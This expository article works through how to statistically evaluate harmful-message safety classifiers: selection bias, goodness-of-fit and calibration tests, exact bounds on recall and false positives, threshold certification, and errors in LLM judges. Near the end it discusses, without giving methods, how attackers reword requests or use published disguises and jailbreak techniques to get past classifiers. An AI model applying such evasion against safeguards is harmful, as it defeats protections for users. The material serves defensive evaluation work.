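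The company can also correct the winner's score without collecting or setting aside any messages. In the example with independent errors, it would subtract 2.8 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the right correction would be 1.4 points, so subtracting 2.8 would make the score too low. Resampling methods estimate the bias from the data instead, but *Valuing Winners* found that some also overcorrect when the top scores are nearly tied. With a clear winner, the uncorrected score was often more accurate than a corrected one or one from split data. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a way to draw valid conclusions about the winner's true performance without assuming that the scores are independent.

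Correcting the winner's score for selection bias doesn't make the choice of winner more reliable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The correction reduced the inflation in the winner's score, but the models remained hard to rank. With a gap that small, the worse model comes first about 44% of the time.

If the winning classifier may block dangerous requests and seems to meet the requirement by a narrow margin, it is usually worth testing on fresh data. B's recall of 86% is so far below the required 95% that the company has no reason to confirm the shortfall with new messages.

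## Testing whether the best-ranked model fits the data

A classifier's score on fresh data shows how well it does on average, but not whether its errors follow a pattern. Goodness-of-fit tests check for such patterns by testing whether a model's probabilities differ from the data by more than chance would explain. A classifier can pass such a test and still fail to meet a requirement, because its probabilities can be accurate even if it gives many harmful messages the same middling score as harmless ones.

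### How a goodness-of-fit test works

To test a model's fit, an analyst chooses a feature of the data to measure and works out how much that measurement would vary from sample to sample if the model were correct. If the real data give a value that the model would almost never produce, the model probably has a systematic error. In the earlier coin example, the 0.4 model predicts 40 heads, but the data had 70.

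The choice of feature determines which errors the test can find. The 0.7 model predicts 70 heads, so it passes a test that counts heads. But suppose the 100 tosses came in streaks and formed only 25 runs, where a run is an unbroken series of heads or of tails. In random order, 70 heads and 30 tails would form 43 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The observed count is 4.3 standard deviations below that average, so the model's assumption that the tosses are independent is wrong. AIC could not reveal this, because all the coin models share that assumption and their log-likelihoods depend only on the number of heads.

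For complicated models, analysts usually fit the model, use it to generate perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets, measure the chosen feature in each, and see where the real value falls among the artificial ones. Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap. A posterior predictive check does the same for Bayesian models, but uses a different plausible parameter value for each artificial dataset to allow for uncertainty about the true value. For the coin, most of these probabilities would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

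Passing means little if the dataset is small. With seven heads in ten tosses, even the 0.4 model narrowly passes at the 5% level.

### Finding the messages that a classifier gets wrong

Classifiers are harder to test because each message has its own probability but only one label. A harmful message that scored 0.2 is not evidence of a mistake, since one in five messages with that score should be harmful. The analyst therefore has to group the messages and compare the predicted and observed numbers of harmful ones in each group. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test (1980) groups them by predicted probability.

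Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within such a group. In an invented example, a classifier gives 400 messages a score of 0.2, and 80 of them are harmful, as predicted. But only 20 of the 200 English messages are harmful, compared with 60 of the 200 Spanish messages. The classifier overstates the risk in English and understates it in Spanish, and grouping the messages by score hides both errors.

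Zhang, Ding and Yang (2019), in *Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?*, introduce a test that searches for revealing groups. They call it BAGofT, for binary adaptive goodness-of-fit test, and know of no earlier goodness-of-fit test for general methods such as neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train the classifier on the training part and calculate its probabilities for both parts.
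3. In the training part, take each item's label minus its predicted probability, and divide by the standard deviation that the probability implies. Then train a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict these residuals from the items' features.
4. Sort the items into groups by predicted residual, so that items whose risk the classifier overstates end up apart from those whose risk it understates. Choose the number of groups that exposes the misfit most clearly.
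5. Apply the same grouping to the validation part and calculate the test statistic.

The statistic is

*T* = Σ*ₖ* [Σ*ᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*)]² / Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is the label, *pᵢ* is the predicted probability, and the inner sums run over the items in group *k*. If the probabilities are right, *T* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups.

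In the language example, the classifier predicts 40 harmful messages in each group, with a variance of 200 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32. The prediction is off by 20 in each group, so each contributes 20²/32, or 12.5, and *T* is 25. A correct classifier would produce a value this high about four times in a million. If all 400 messages were in one group, the two errors would cancel and *T* would be 0.

The data are split because a search through many groupings will find one where the model seems to fit badly just by chance. The validation part wasn't used in the search, so a chance pattern is unlikely to recur there. The result can still depend on how the data happened to be split, so Zhang and colleagues average the p-values from several splits and use a parametric bootstrap to assess the average. They found that 10 to 20 splits are usually enough.

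Because BAGofT retrains the classifier, it tests a training procedure rather than a finished classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on 90%, 75% and 50% of the data in turn. If the test rejects only at 50%, the procedure fits well when it has enough data. If the test rejects at all three, the procedure fails to capture something about how the data arise.

A company with a frozen classifier could skip the training, search for groups in one part of its labelled messages, and test those groups on the rest. It would need to describe each message by features such as language, length and topic, and the test could detect only errors related to those features.

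### What BAGofT found

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues left out a variable, an interaction or a squared term from otherwise correct models, and compared BAGofT with three older tests, including Hosmer-Lemeshow. BAGofT detected the flaw most often in every case, though one of the older tests came close in two of the three settings. When the models were correct, its false alarm rate tended to be below the nominal rate in small samples.

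Another experiment tested three training methods on 500 observations with 1,000 features each. A form of logistic regression passed when the true relationship was linear and failed when it was not, regardless of which of the three shares of the data was used for training. XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, passed in both cases. Random forests did worse because each tree uses only some of the features and tends to miss the few that matter.

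On real data, the test also helped to locate the error. One model used seven summary variables to predict Alzheimer's disease from the micro-RNA measurements of 1,309 people. The older tests gave p-values between 0.17 and 0.42, so none rejected the model, but BAGofT gave a p-value of 0. The random forest identified a ninth variable that the model had not used, and the model passed once Zhang and colleagues added it. This pass is weaker evidence of a good fit than it looks, because the same data had suggested adding the variable.

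Another experiment compared four classifiers that detect COVID-19 in 628 chest scans:

| Classifier | p-value with 90%, 75% and 50% of data for training | Accuracy with 90% for training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 1 neuron | 0.03, 0.00, 0.00 | 71% |
| Neural network, 7 neurons | 0.62, 1.00, 0.32 | 72% |
| XGBoost, 10 trees | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 65% |
| XGBoost, 500 trees | 1.00, 0.25, 0.60 | 72% |

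The two neural networks differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, but the smaller one has a systematic defect that the test detects. The two classifiers that passed the test still got 28% of the scans wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept.

Zhang and colleagues note that BAGofT may fail to detect overfitting, because an overfitted classifier's residuals show little sign of misfit on its training data. A company could largely avoid this problem by searching for groups in messages that weren't used to train the classifier.

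### Calibrated but not useful

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is also a calibration test, because it compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. A company can do the same for a single range of scores. If 500 messages score about 0.80 and the classifier is calibrated, about 400 of them should be harmful, with a standard deviation of 8.9. If only 360 are harmful, the count is 4.5 standard deviations too low.

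A calibration error averaged over many groups needs a similar comparison, because chance alone keeps it above zero. With ten groups of 100 messages and probabilities near 0.5, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 4 percentage points. The company can find the chance level for its own test set by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the classifier's probabilities and recalculating the error.

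A calibrated classifier may still be unable to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. For example, the uninformative classifier from earlier is perfectly calibrated on the invented test set, where one message in ten is harmful, because it forecasts 0.1 for every message.

A less extreme classifier might give 2,500 of the 10,000 messages a probability of 0.30 and the other 7,500 a probability of 0.033. If 750 messages in the first group and 250 in the second are harmful, this classifier is also perfectly calibrated. But 1,750 harmless messages receive the higher score, and a false positive rate of 1% allows only 90 false alarms. The company could flag only a random 5% of the messages with that score, which would catch about 39 harmful messages, for a recall of 4%.

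Conversely, a classifier can fail a calibration test and still be the best choice, as B is at the company's threshold.

### Reference points for log loss

A's log loss of 0.140 is easier to interpret next to the constant forecast's 0.325. A removes 57% of that loss:

| Invented classifier | Log loss | Share of the constant forecast's loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 0.1 | 0.325 | 0% |
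| Two scores, 0.30 and 0.033 | 0.262 | 19% |
| C | 0.210 | 35% |
| B | 0.150 | 54% |
| A | 0.140 | 57% |
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 100% |

This percentage depends on how common harmful messages are, but not on which other candidates the company tests. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, a constant forecast of 0.001, which requires no classifier, would have a log loss of about 0.008. A classifier with a log loss of 0.140 on that traffic would be far worse. The company therefore has to calculate both losses on the same messages.

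Even an ideal classifier may be unable to reach zero, because some messages are ambiguous and reasonable reviewers label them differently. The company can estimate this unavoidable loss by having several people label the same messages independently. If a share *q* of reviewers would call a message harmful, the best possible forecast for one reviewer's label is *q*, and its expected loss is

−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

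The average over all messages is the lowest log loss that any classifier could expect. It is also an estimate of the term that cancels when analysts compare models by Kullback-Leibler divergence. When reviewers all agree on a message, the loss is 0, and when they split evenly it is 0.693. Suppose that reviewers split evenly on some of the test messages and agree on the rest:

| Share of messages with an even split | Lowest possible log loss | Share of the removable loss that A removes |
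|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57% |
| 5% | 0.035 | 64% |
| 15% | 0.104 | 84% |

In the last case, even an ideal replacement for A could lower the log loss only from 0.140 to 0.104. To improve much further, the company would have to make its labels less ambiguous, for example by writing a clearer policy. Using majority votes instead of single reviewers' labels would also make the reference labels vary less and reduce the lowest possible loss.

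The estimate needs more than a couple of labels per message. If reviewers would split evenly on a message, two of them still agree half the time, which makes the message look unambiguous. With two labels, the formula therefore gives 0.347 on average instead of 0.693, and with ten it gives about 0.64. Two labels per message are enough for the Brier score, because its lowest possible value is half the rate at which two reviewers disagree.

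### When researchers tested their best-ranked models

Ecologists have used information criteria to compare models for decades. In *Model selection using information criteria, but is the "best" model any good?*, Mac Nally, Duncan and colleagues (2018) examined papers in six leading ecology journals. More than half of the papers that compared models this way did not evaluate whether the best one explained or predicted the data adequately.

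Evolutionary biologists have measured how often the best-ranked model fails to fit the data. In *Model adequacy and the macroevolution of angiosperm functional traits*, Pennell, Fitzjohn and colleagues (2015) compared three models of how a trait changes along an evolutionary tree, using 337 datasets on the seed mass, leaf area per unit of mass and leaf nitrogen of flowering plants. In the first model, the trait drifts at random. In the second, an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, it drifts but tends to return to an optimum. In the third, an early-burst model, it changes quickly at first and then more slowly.

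The counts appear in Pennell (2015), in *Modeling the dynamics of phenotypic diversity across deep time*, a dissertation that includes a version of the study. AIC favoured the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model in 236 of the 337 datasets. The researchers then simulated 1,000 datasets from each winning model and compared six features with the real data. Only 133 of the winners, or 39%, passed on all six. Testing six features raises the chance of a false alarm, but in simulations with a correct model it reached only about 20%, far below the 61% that failed here. (The datasets overlap, so they do not amount to 337 independent trials.)

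A model can have a high Akaike weight and still fit the data poorly. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model had a weight above 0.97 for seed mass in both the mahogany family and the beech family. It passed all six checks for the mahoganies but failed two for the beeches, where closely related species differed more than the model predicted. Pennell suspects errors in the evolutionary tree, and suggests that the model often ranks first because it can accommodate such errors, not because it describes the biology.

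*Evaluating the Performance of Widely Used Phylogenetic Models for Gene Expression Evolution* (Dimayacyac, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to 145,927 combinations of genes and tissues. The best-ranked model passed all five checks in 61% of cases. Some of the failures must be false alarms, since five independent checks at the 5% level would reject a correct model 23% of the time. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model ranked first in 66% of cases but passed in only about 63% of those, so ranking first was weak evidence that it fitted well. *Model adequacy tests for probabilistic models of chromosome-number evolution* (Rice and Mayrose, 2021) also found that the best-ranked model fitted poorly in many of 200 plant genera, more often in large genera and in those with hybrids.

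Researchers in psychology often leave out available checks of absolute fit. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* covers 313 uses of this method, which sorts people into hidden groups by their answers. Researchers reported any part of the standard chi-squared test of fit for only 52 of these uses (16.6%), and all of it for only eight.

Absolute fit is technically difficult to test for cognitive diagnosis models, which infer from exam answers which skills a student has mastered. *Limited-Information Goodness-of-Fit Testing of Diagnostic Classification Item Response Models* (Hansen, Cai and colleagues, 2017) describes the methods for doing so as relatively underdeveloped. The classical tests compare the predicted and observed frequency of every possible pattern of answers. An exam with 30 right-or-wrong questions has about a billion patterns, so almost none of them occur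 in the data. Newer tests use less detailed information, such as the answers to each of the 435 pairs of questions.

Some researchers in this field do check whether models fit the data before ranking them. *Assessing Students’ Translation Competence* compares four such models, finds that all four pass tests based on pairs of questions, and only then uses AIC and BIC to choose among them.

### How much misfit matters

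One reply to these failures is that no model is exactly right, so a large enough dataset will reject any of them. Suppose that 79% of the messages that a classifier scores at 0.80 are harmful. Few companies would care about an error of one percentage point, but a test will eventually detect it:

| Messages scoring 0.80 | Harmful | Standard deviations below the prediction | 95% interval for the error, in percentage points |
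|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 395 | 0.6 | −2.6 to 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 3,950 | 1.8 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 50,000 | 39,500 | 5.6 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

The reply is right that rejection alone is little evidence about usefulness, but the company should still measure the misfit. If it decides in advance to tolerate errors of up to three points, it can require the whole interval to lie within that limit. The classifier then passes with 5,000 or 50,000 messages, while 500 are too few to decide. Under this rule, more data makes it easier for a nearly correct classifier to pass, and a bad classifier no longer benefits from a small test set.

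How much misfit to accept is partly a matter of judgement. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* used a common fit index to choose the best-fitting model from each of 220 studies. Of these models, 64.5% were "unacceptable" by one set of published cutoffs, but by a more lenient set 47.6% were "reasonable" and another 35.4% were "close". A company can instead set its own limit by working out how large an error would change its decisions.

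Sample size also explains only some of the failures in evolutionary biology. Larger plant groups showed more misfit, partly because more data makes errors easier to detect. But Pennell points out that if one Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process had described all flowering plants, misfit would not have grown with group size.

Whether a poor fit matters depends on the question. The plant data rarely resembled an early burst, so Pennell considers it safe to conclude that early bursts are uncommon, even though the best-ranked models often fitted badly. Estimates of how fast traits evolve are less safe, because they depend on the model being good. Rice and Mayrose showed in simulations that inadequate models can increase the errors in several kinds of conclusion about chromosome evolution. Zhang and colleagues think a classifier's fit doesn't need testing if its accuracy is already fully acceptable.

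When a classifier falls short, the pattern of its errors can show where to improve it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 harmful test messages are in Spanish, and that B misses 60 of these but only 80 of the other 900. The company could send Spanish messages to a second classifier. Even if that classifier caught every harmful one, the combined recall would be 92%, still below the required 95%. The company would also have to reduce B's misses in other languages.

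## Testing whether a classifier meets a stated error limit

Whether a classifier stays within its error limits is a separate question from whether its probabilities fit the data. Suppose that an invented classifier gives every message in the company's test set one of two scores:

| Score | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 970 | 45 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 30 | 8,955 | 0.3% |

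The probabilities are badly wrong, and a goodness-of-fit test would reject them. But if the company flags every message that scores 0.35, it gets 97% recall at a false positive rate of 0.5%, which meets its requirement of at least 95% recall and a false positive rate of at most 1%. The earlier classifier with scores of 0.30 and 0.033 was perfectly calibrated but could catch only about 4% of harmful messages at a false positive rate of 1%.

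Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, reports a real pair of classifiers that differ in the same way. The test data include 238 harmless Chinese legal and compliance questions, many containing alarming words. A conventional machine learning classifier had a calibration error of 13.1% and wrongly flagged 14 of the questions (5.9%). A newer model, used without further training, had a calibration error of 5.4% but wrongly flagged 85 (35.7%). A company that can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 10% would have to reject the better-calibrated model.

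### Where the limits come from

The AI Security Institute's principles, published in February 2025, advise developers to state their requirements first and to have outside parties gather or assess some of the evidence. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, covers how to set thresholds on safeguard metrics for a given level of risk. In its example, a developer hires testers to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then enters this estimate into an "uplift model", along with results from tests of the AI system's dangerous capabilities and an analysis of likely attackers. The model estimates how much real misuse the safeguards would deter, and so how much risk remains.

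The hypothetical company can make a cruder calculation of the same kind. Suppose it handles a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and estimates that one in 5,000 harmful messages that get through leads to a serious incident. Without a classifier, it would expect 73 incidents a year. If it will accept at most four, then

minimum recall = 1 − 4/73 = 94.5%,

which it rounds up to 95%.

The limit on false positives depends on what users will tolerate and how much staff can handle. If 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal and staff can handle 500 appeals a day, the company can wrongly block 10,000 of its 999,000 harmless messages a day, or about 1%. The limit would be much stricter if staff had to review every flag and could handle only 2,000 a day. At a recall of 95%, 950 of those flags would be correct, so at most 1,050 could be false positives, or about 0.1% of harmless messages.

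These limits are only as accurate as the estimates used to set them. If one in 1,000 missed messages led to an incident instead of one in 5,000, the minimum recall would be 98.9%. The company should record its estimates along with the limits so it can revise both when it learns more.

### How much a test result supports

A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages in a test may have a true recall below 95%. To allow for chance, the company can calculate an exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower bound on recall is the true recall at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time.

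B caught 860 of 1,000 harmful messages, so the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds on its catch rate are about 84% and 88%. Because even the upper bound is below the required 95%, B clearly fails, and more testing would not help. If a classifier's bounds were on either side of 95%, the company would not yet know whether it met the requirement.

To pass a test with 1,000 harmful messages, a classifier may miss at most 38, even though 50 misses would give a measured recall of exactly 95%. A classifier with a true recall of 97% would pass about 94% of the time, but one with a true recall of 96% would pass only about 41%. A company that wants a good chance of passing needs either a classifier with a true recall well above 95% or a larger test.

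The smallest useful test is one with no misses. If a classifier's true recall were 95%, it would catch all of *n* independent harmful messages with probability 0.95*ⁿ*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. Each miss raises the number needed:

| Harmful messages missed | Messages needed to support recall of at least 95% | Messages needed to support recall of at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
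| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

As with the model confidence set, the company has to fix the number of messages in advance. Good classifiers will often fail a test with only 59 messages, since one with a true recall of 99% would miss at least one message 45% of the time.

Stricter limits take many more messages to test. Supporting a recall of 99.9% takes 2,995 harmful messages without a miss. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI models' harmful outputs. The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful output, that is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, which takes 299 prompts. But the same result would be 77% as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish between those two rates.

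### One false positive in 238

After training on compliance questions, the model in COGNIT-Guard wrongly flagged 1 of the 238 harmless questions, or 0.42%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 2.0%, so the result doesn't show that the model meets a 1% limit. (Chen reports a two-sided interval of 0.07% to 2.34%.) The test was too small to support that limit, since even no false positives in 238 questions would give an upper bound of 1.25%. With one false positive, a test would need 473 harmless questions to support a 1% limit.

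The model missed 6 of 369 violations, which gives a lower bound on recall of about 96.8%. It therefore meets the hypothetical company's recall requirement on this benchmark, but whether it meets the false positive limit remains undecided.

### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed limit

The company set the thresholds of A, B and C so that each classifier flagged exactly 90 of the 9,000 harmless test messages. This is a common way to apply a 1% limit, but about half the time it produces a true error rate above the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets and a limit of 5%. When they chose the threshold that just kept the measured error rate within the limit, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation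 did no better.

Neyman-Pearson classification puts a limit on the more important kind of error and then minimises the other kind. Tong and colleagues' algorithm does this for any classifier that produces scores. To limit false positives, it works as follows:

1. Set aside harmless messages that played no part in training.
2. Score these messages and sort them by score.
3. Calculate how many of them the classifier may flag, so that the probability of a true false positive rate above the limit is at most 5%.
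4. Set the lowest threshold that flags no more than that number.

With 9,000 harmless messages and a 1% limit, the classifier may flag 74, not 90. B's recall would then fall slightly below 86%.

The company could instead limit misses by choosing the threshold from the scores of the 1,000 harmful messages. The classifier would then be allowed to miss at most 38 of them. B misses 50 even at a false positive rate of 20%, so to meet that limit it would have to wrongly flag more than 20% of harmless messages.

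The guarantee requires at least 59 messages of the prioritised kind for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the same number as a test with no misses. This requirement can be a problem when the important cases are rare. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using data in which only 60 of 6,365 observations were onsets. They suggested that political scientists who wanted to keep false alarms below 40% might have to accept an upper bound of 20% on missed onsets, at 90% confidence.

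### Testing several thresholds and limits at once

A company usually wants to limit both kinds of error and to try more than one threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for doing this. For each threshold, the company tests the null hypothesis that the threshold breaks at least one limit. It calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one as the threshold's p-value, so a threshold has to pass on both limits. If there are several thresholds, the company can divide the 5% error allowance equally among them (a Bonferroni correction).

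Suppose a supplier offers the company a much improved version of B, and the company tests three thresholds on new messages:

| Threshold | Harmful messages missed, of 1,000 | Harmless messages flagged, of 9,000 | p-value for recall | p-value for false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 45 | 50 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 62 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 85 | below 0.001 | 0.32 |

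All three thresholds meet both limits in the sample. But each p-value must be at most 0.05/3, or 0.017, so only the threshold of 0.60 passes. If several thresholds passed, the company could choose any of them, even using the same data again, because the guarantee covers all of them together. If none passed, the method would return no threshold, as it would for the original B.

When there are many thresholds, the correction makes it harder for any of them to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, in which the company orders the thresholds in advance, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. The results depend heavily on the order. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) uses Learn then Test to decide which hospital alarms a system can safely suppress. When the study started from the lowest threshold, the sequence stopped at the first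 step in 15 of 18 runs, because the system suppressed no alarms at that threshold and so there was no evidence that suppressing them was safe.

Some guard models have no threshold to adjust, because they return only a decision to block or allow. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) vary the model's written instructions instead. One of their methods generates several sets of instructions from training data and tests each set on separate data against a limit on missed attacks. From the sets that pass, it picks the one that wrongly blocks the fewest harmless messages. With 20 sets, each would have to pass at the 0.25% level, so supporting a recall of 95% with no misses would take 117 attacks instead of the 59 needed for a single set at the 5% level.

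A second method uses the test results to write better instructions. To keep the guarantee valid, it releases only limited information about the results and stops once it has used up a fixed allowance. In experiments on four datasets, including ones covering hidden malicious instructions and leaks of sensitive information, Jawad and colleagues found that the selected instructions consistently met the target rate of missed attacks on new test data.

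Such a guarantee only restricts how often the procedure approves a classifier or setting that breaks the limit, so a procedure that never approved anything would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that 95% of approved classifiers meet the limit. If every classifier a company tested had a true recall just below 95%, nearly 5% of them would pass, and all of those passes would be mistakes.

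### Limits for each kind of harm and each group

A classifier can meet an overall limit and still fail badly on one kind of message. Suppose it misses 38 of 1,000 harmful messages, which is just good enough to pass. If 100 of the 1,000 messages are in Spanish and 30 of the misses are among them, its recall is only 70% in Spanish, compared with 99% in other languages.

The effect of training can also differ by type of harm. In Chen's study, training only on compliance data raised accuracy on a separate benchmark's questions about illegal activities from 59% to 65%, but lowered accuracy on its questions about offensive content from 55% to 47%.

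The company can set a separate limit for each harm, such as at least 99% recall for help with weapons and at least 80% for insults. It may also need a separate false positive limit for each group of users, because a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of all harmless messages may block a much higher share of one group's. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines a limit on one kind of error with a fairness criterion that compares error rates across protected groups.

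Each limit needs enough data of its own. To be 95% confident that all ten harm types meet a 95% recall limit, the company can test each type at the 0.5% level. It then needs 104 harmful messages per type, or 1,040 in total, and the classifier must catch all of them.

Some groups will be too small to test. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, divides its error allowance among tests of every candidate, both overall and in each subgroup. If a subgroup fails its test, the method withholds that subgroup's certificate but keeps the overall one. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of a safety check in surgical videos, certifies limits only for groups with at least 60 relevant training videos. A company that follows either approach should say which groups it has not certified, since a reader could assume that an overall certificate covers every group.

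### When future messages differ from the test

All these guarantees assume that the test messages are independent draws from the same distribution as the future messages. Chen's results show that a limit met on one set of messages can be badly exceeded on another. A version of COGNIT-Guard trained on a wider mix of examples also wrongly flagged 1 of the 238 compliance questions. On SafetyBench-ZH, a general Chinese safety benchmark, it wrongly flagged 279 of 1,406 harmless items, or 19.8%, about ten times the upper bound from the compliance questions. Updating the underlying model can also invalidate a threshold, as Shire and Kim found with probes.

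A random sample of recent messages from the company's own service is the best basis for a test, but collecting one is slow. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to label about 59,000 messages to find 59 harmful ones. Searching only among messages that the current classifier flagged or users reported is faster, but it makes recall look too high because the test then includes few of the harmful messages that the classifier misses.

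Related messages, such as rewordings of one jailbreak, make exact bounds look too precise, as they do standard errors. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, deals with this by combining all the images from an examination into one score and counting each examination once. A company could count each conversation or attack method once, but it would then be testing recall per conversation or method, not per message.

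### People who adapt to the classifier

A random sample of past messages cannot establish a limit on a classifier's error rate against people who change their behaviour to evade it. Suppose a classifier catches 980 of 1,000 sampled harmful messages, which gives a lower bound of about 97% on its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches. Someone then publishes a disguise that always gets past it, and the senders of 30% of harmful messages start using it. Recall falls to about 69%. The calculation was correct, but it described messages that people wrote before they knew about the disguise.

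This concern is realistic. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

Even without a new technique, people can keep rewording a request. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting past a classifier with 95% recall, someone who tried 14 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on misses per message therefore doesn't limit how many determined people succeed. This is a good reason to measure how much effort attackers need, as the Institute's example does, and to keep measuring it after release, such as by paying people who report jailbreaks.

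Attack tests can be much more informative than fixed prompts, but only if they distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones. Kaur gives an invented example in which an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both systems, its failure would provide no evidence. The company therefore needs to know how its testers perform against classifiers known to be weak or strong before it can interpret their failure against a new one.

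## Errors in the labels and judges used for scoring

Recall, false positive rates and log loss are all calculated as if the reference labels were correct, but the people and models that supply the labels make mistakes. Reviewers cannot read millions of messages, so companies often use a judge, a language model that labels messages as harmful or harmless. A judge is itself a safety classifier, and its errors distort the score of every classifier it helps to test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

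### How a perfect classifier can fail

Suppose the company in the invented example uses a judge that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful. On the test set of 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless messages, the judge labels 1,080 messages as harmful, of which 900 are harmful and 180 are harmless.

A perfect classifier flags exactly the 1,000 harmful messages. Only 900 of these are among the judge's 1,080, so its recall appears to be 83%. Its other 100 flags look like false positives among the 8,920 messages that the judge labelled harmless. The perfect classifier therefore seems to break both of the company's limits, while a copy of the judge, which really does break both, gets a perfect score:

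| Invented classifier | True recall | True false positive rate | Apparent recall | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 0% | 83% | 1.1% |
| Copy of the judge | 90% | 2% | 100% | 0% |

A perfect classifier's apparent recall equals the judge's precision. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, that would be only about 4%, because in every million messages the judge would label 900 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones as harmful. Judge errors can distort log loss even more, since a single error makes it infinite for a perfect classifier that gives only probabilities of 0 and 1.

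### When label errors change the order

Judge errors affect the number of harmful messages that a classifier appears to catch in two ways:

apparent catches = true catches − catches that the judge missed + false positives that the judge shares.

Suppose first that the judge's errors are unrelated to the candidates' errors. The judge then misses 10% of the harmful messages that each candidate catches and shares 2% of its false positives. B appears to catch 860 − 86 + 1.8, or about 776 of the 1,080 messages marked harmful. In general,

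apparent recall = *a* × recall + (1 − *a*) × false positive rate,

where *a* is the judge's precision. If the candidates have the same false positive rate, the one with the highest true recall also has the highest apparent recall. The judge makes them all look worse and shrinks the gaps between them, but leaves the order intact.

Shared errors can reverse the order. Suppose that A and the judge learned from the same data, so that A misses every harmful message that the judge misses. A then loses no credit for catching messages that the judge mislabelled, and narrowly overtakes B. If all of A's false positives are also among the judge's, A's lead is large:

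| Invented case | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78% | 86% |
| Judge's errors unrelated to either candidate's | 65.2% | 71.8% |
| A shares the judge's misses | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| A also shares the judge's false positives | 80.6% | 71.8% |

B actually catches 80 more harmful messages than A, but it loses credit for 86 that the judge missed. B still scores higher only if its true lead is larger than the credit A gains by sharing more of the judge's mistakes. A larger test set does not help, because all these numbers grow in proportion.

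Judge labels can also lead the company to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose it sets B's threshold so that B flags 1% of the messages the judge labelled harmless, which is 89 messages. Of the messages labelled harmless, 100 are really harmful. If B's recall at the new threshold is 70%, then 70 of the 89 flags are correct and only 19 are false positives. The true false positive rate is then about 0.2%, so the threshold is much stricter than the company intended.

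Judges also distort rankings in practice. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared judges' labels with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They found that uncorrected judge labels could rank the chatbots differently from the users' votes.

### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

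In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect screening tests that also works for judges. The messages that a judge marks include the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it marks by mistake. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, then

share marked = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate,

where the recall and false positive rate are the judge's. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

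π = (share marked − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

The hypothetical judge flags 10.8% of the test messages, so the corrected share is (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or exactly 10%. Papers such as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) write the formula using sensitivity (the judge's recall) and specificity (one minus its false positive rate).

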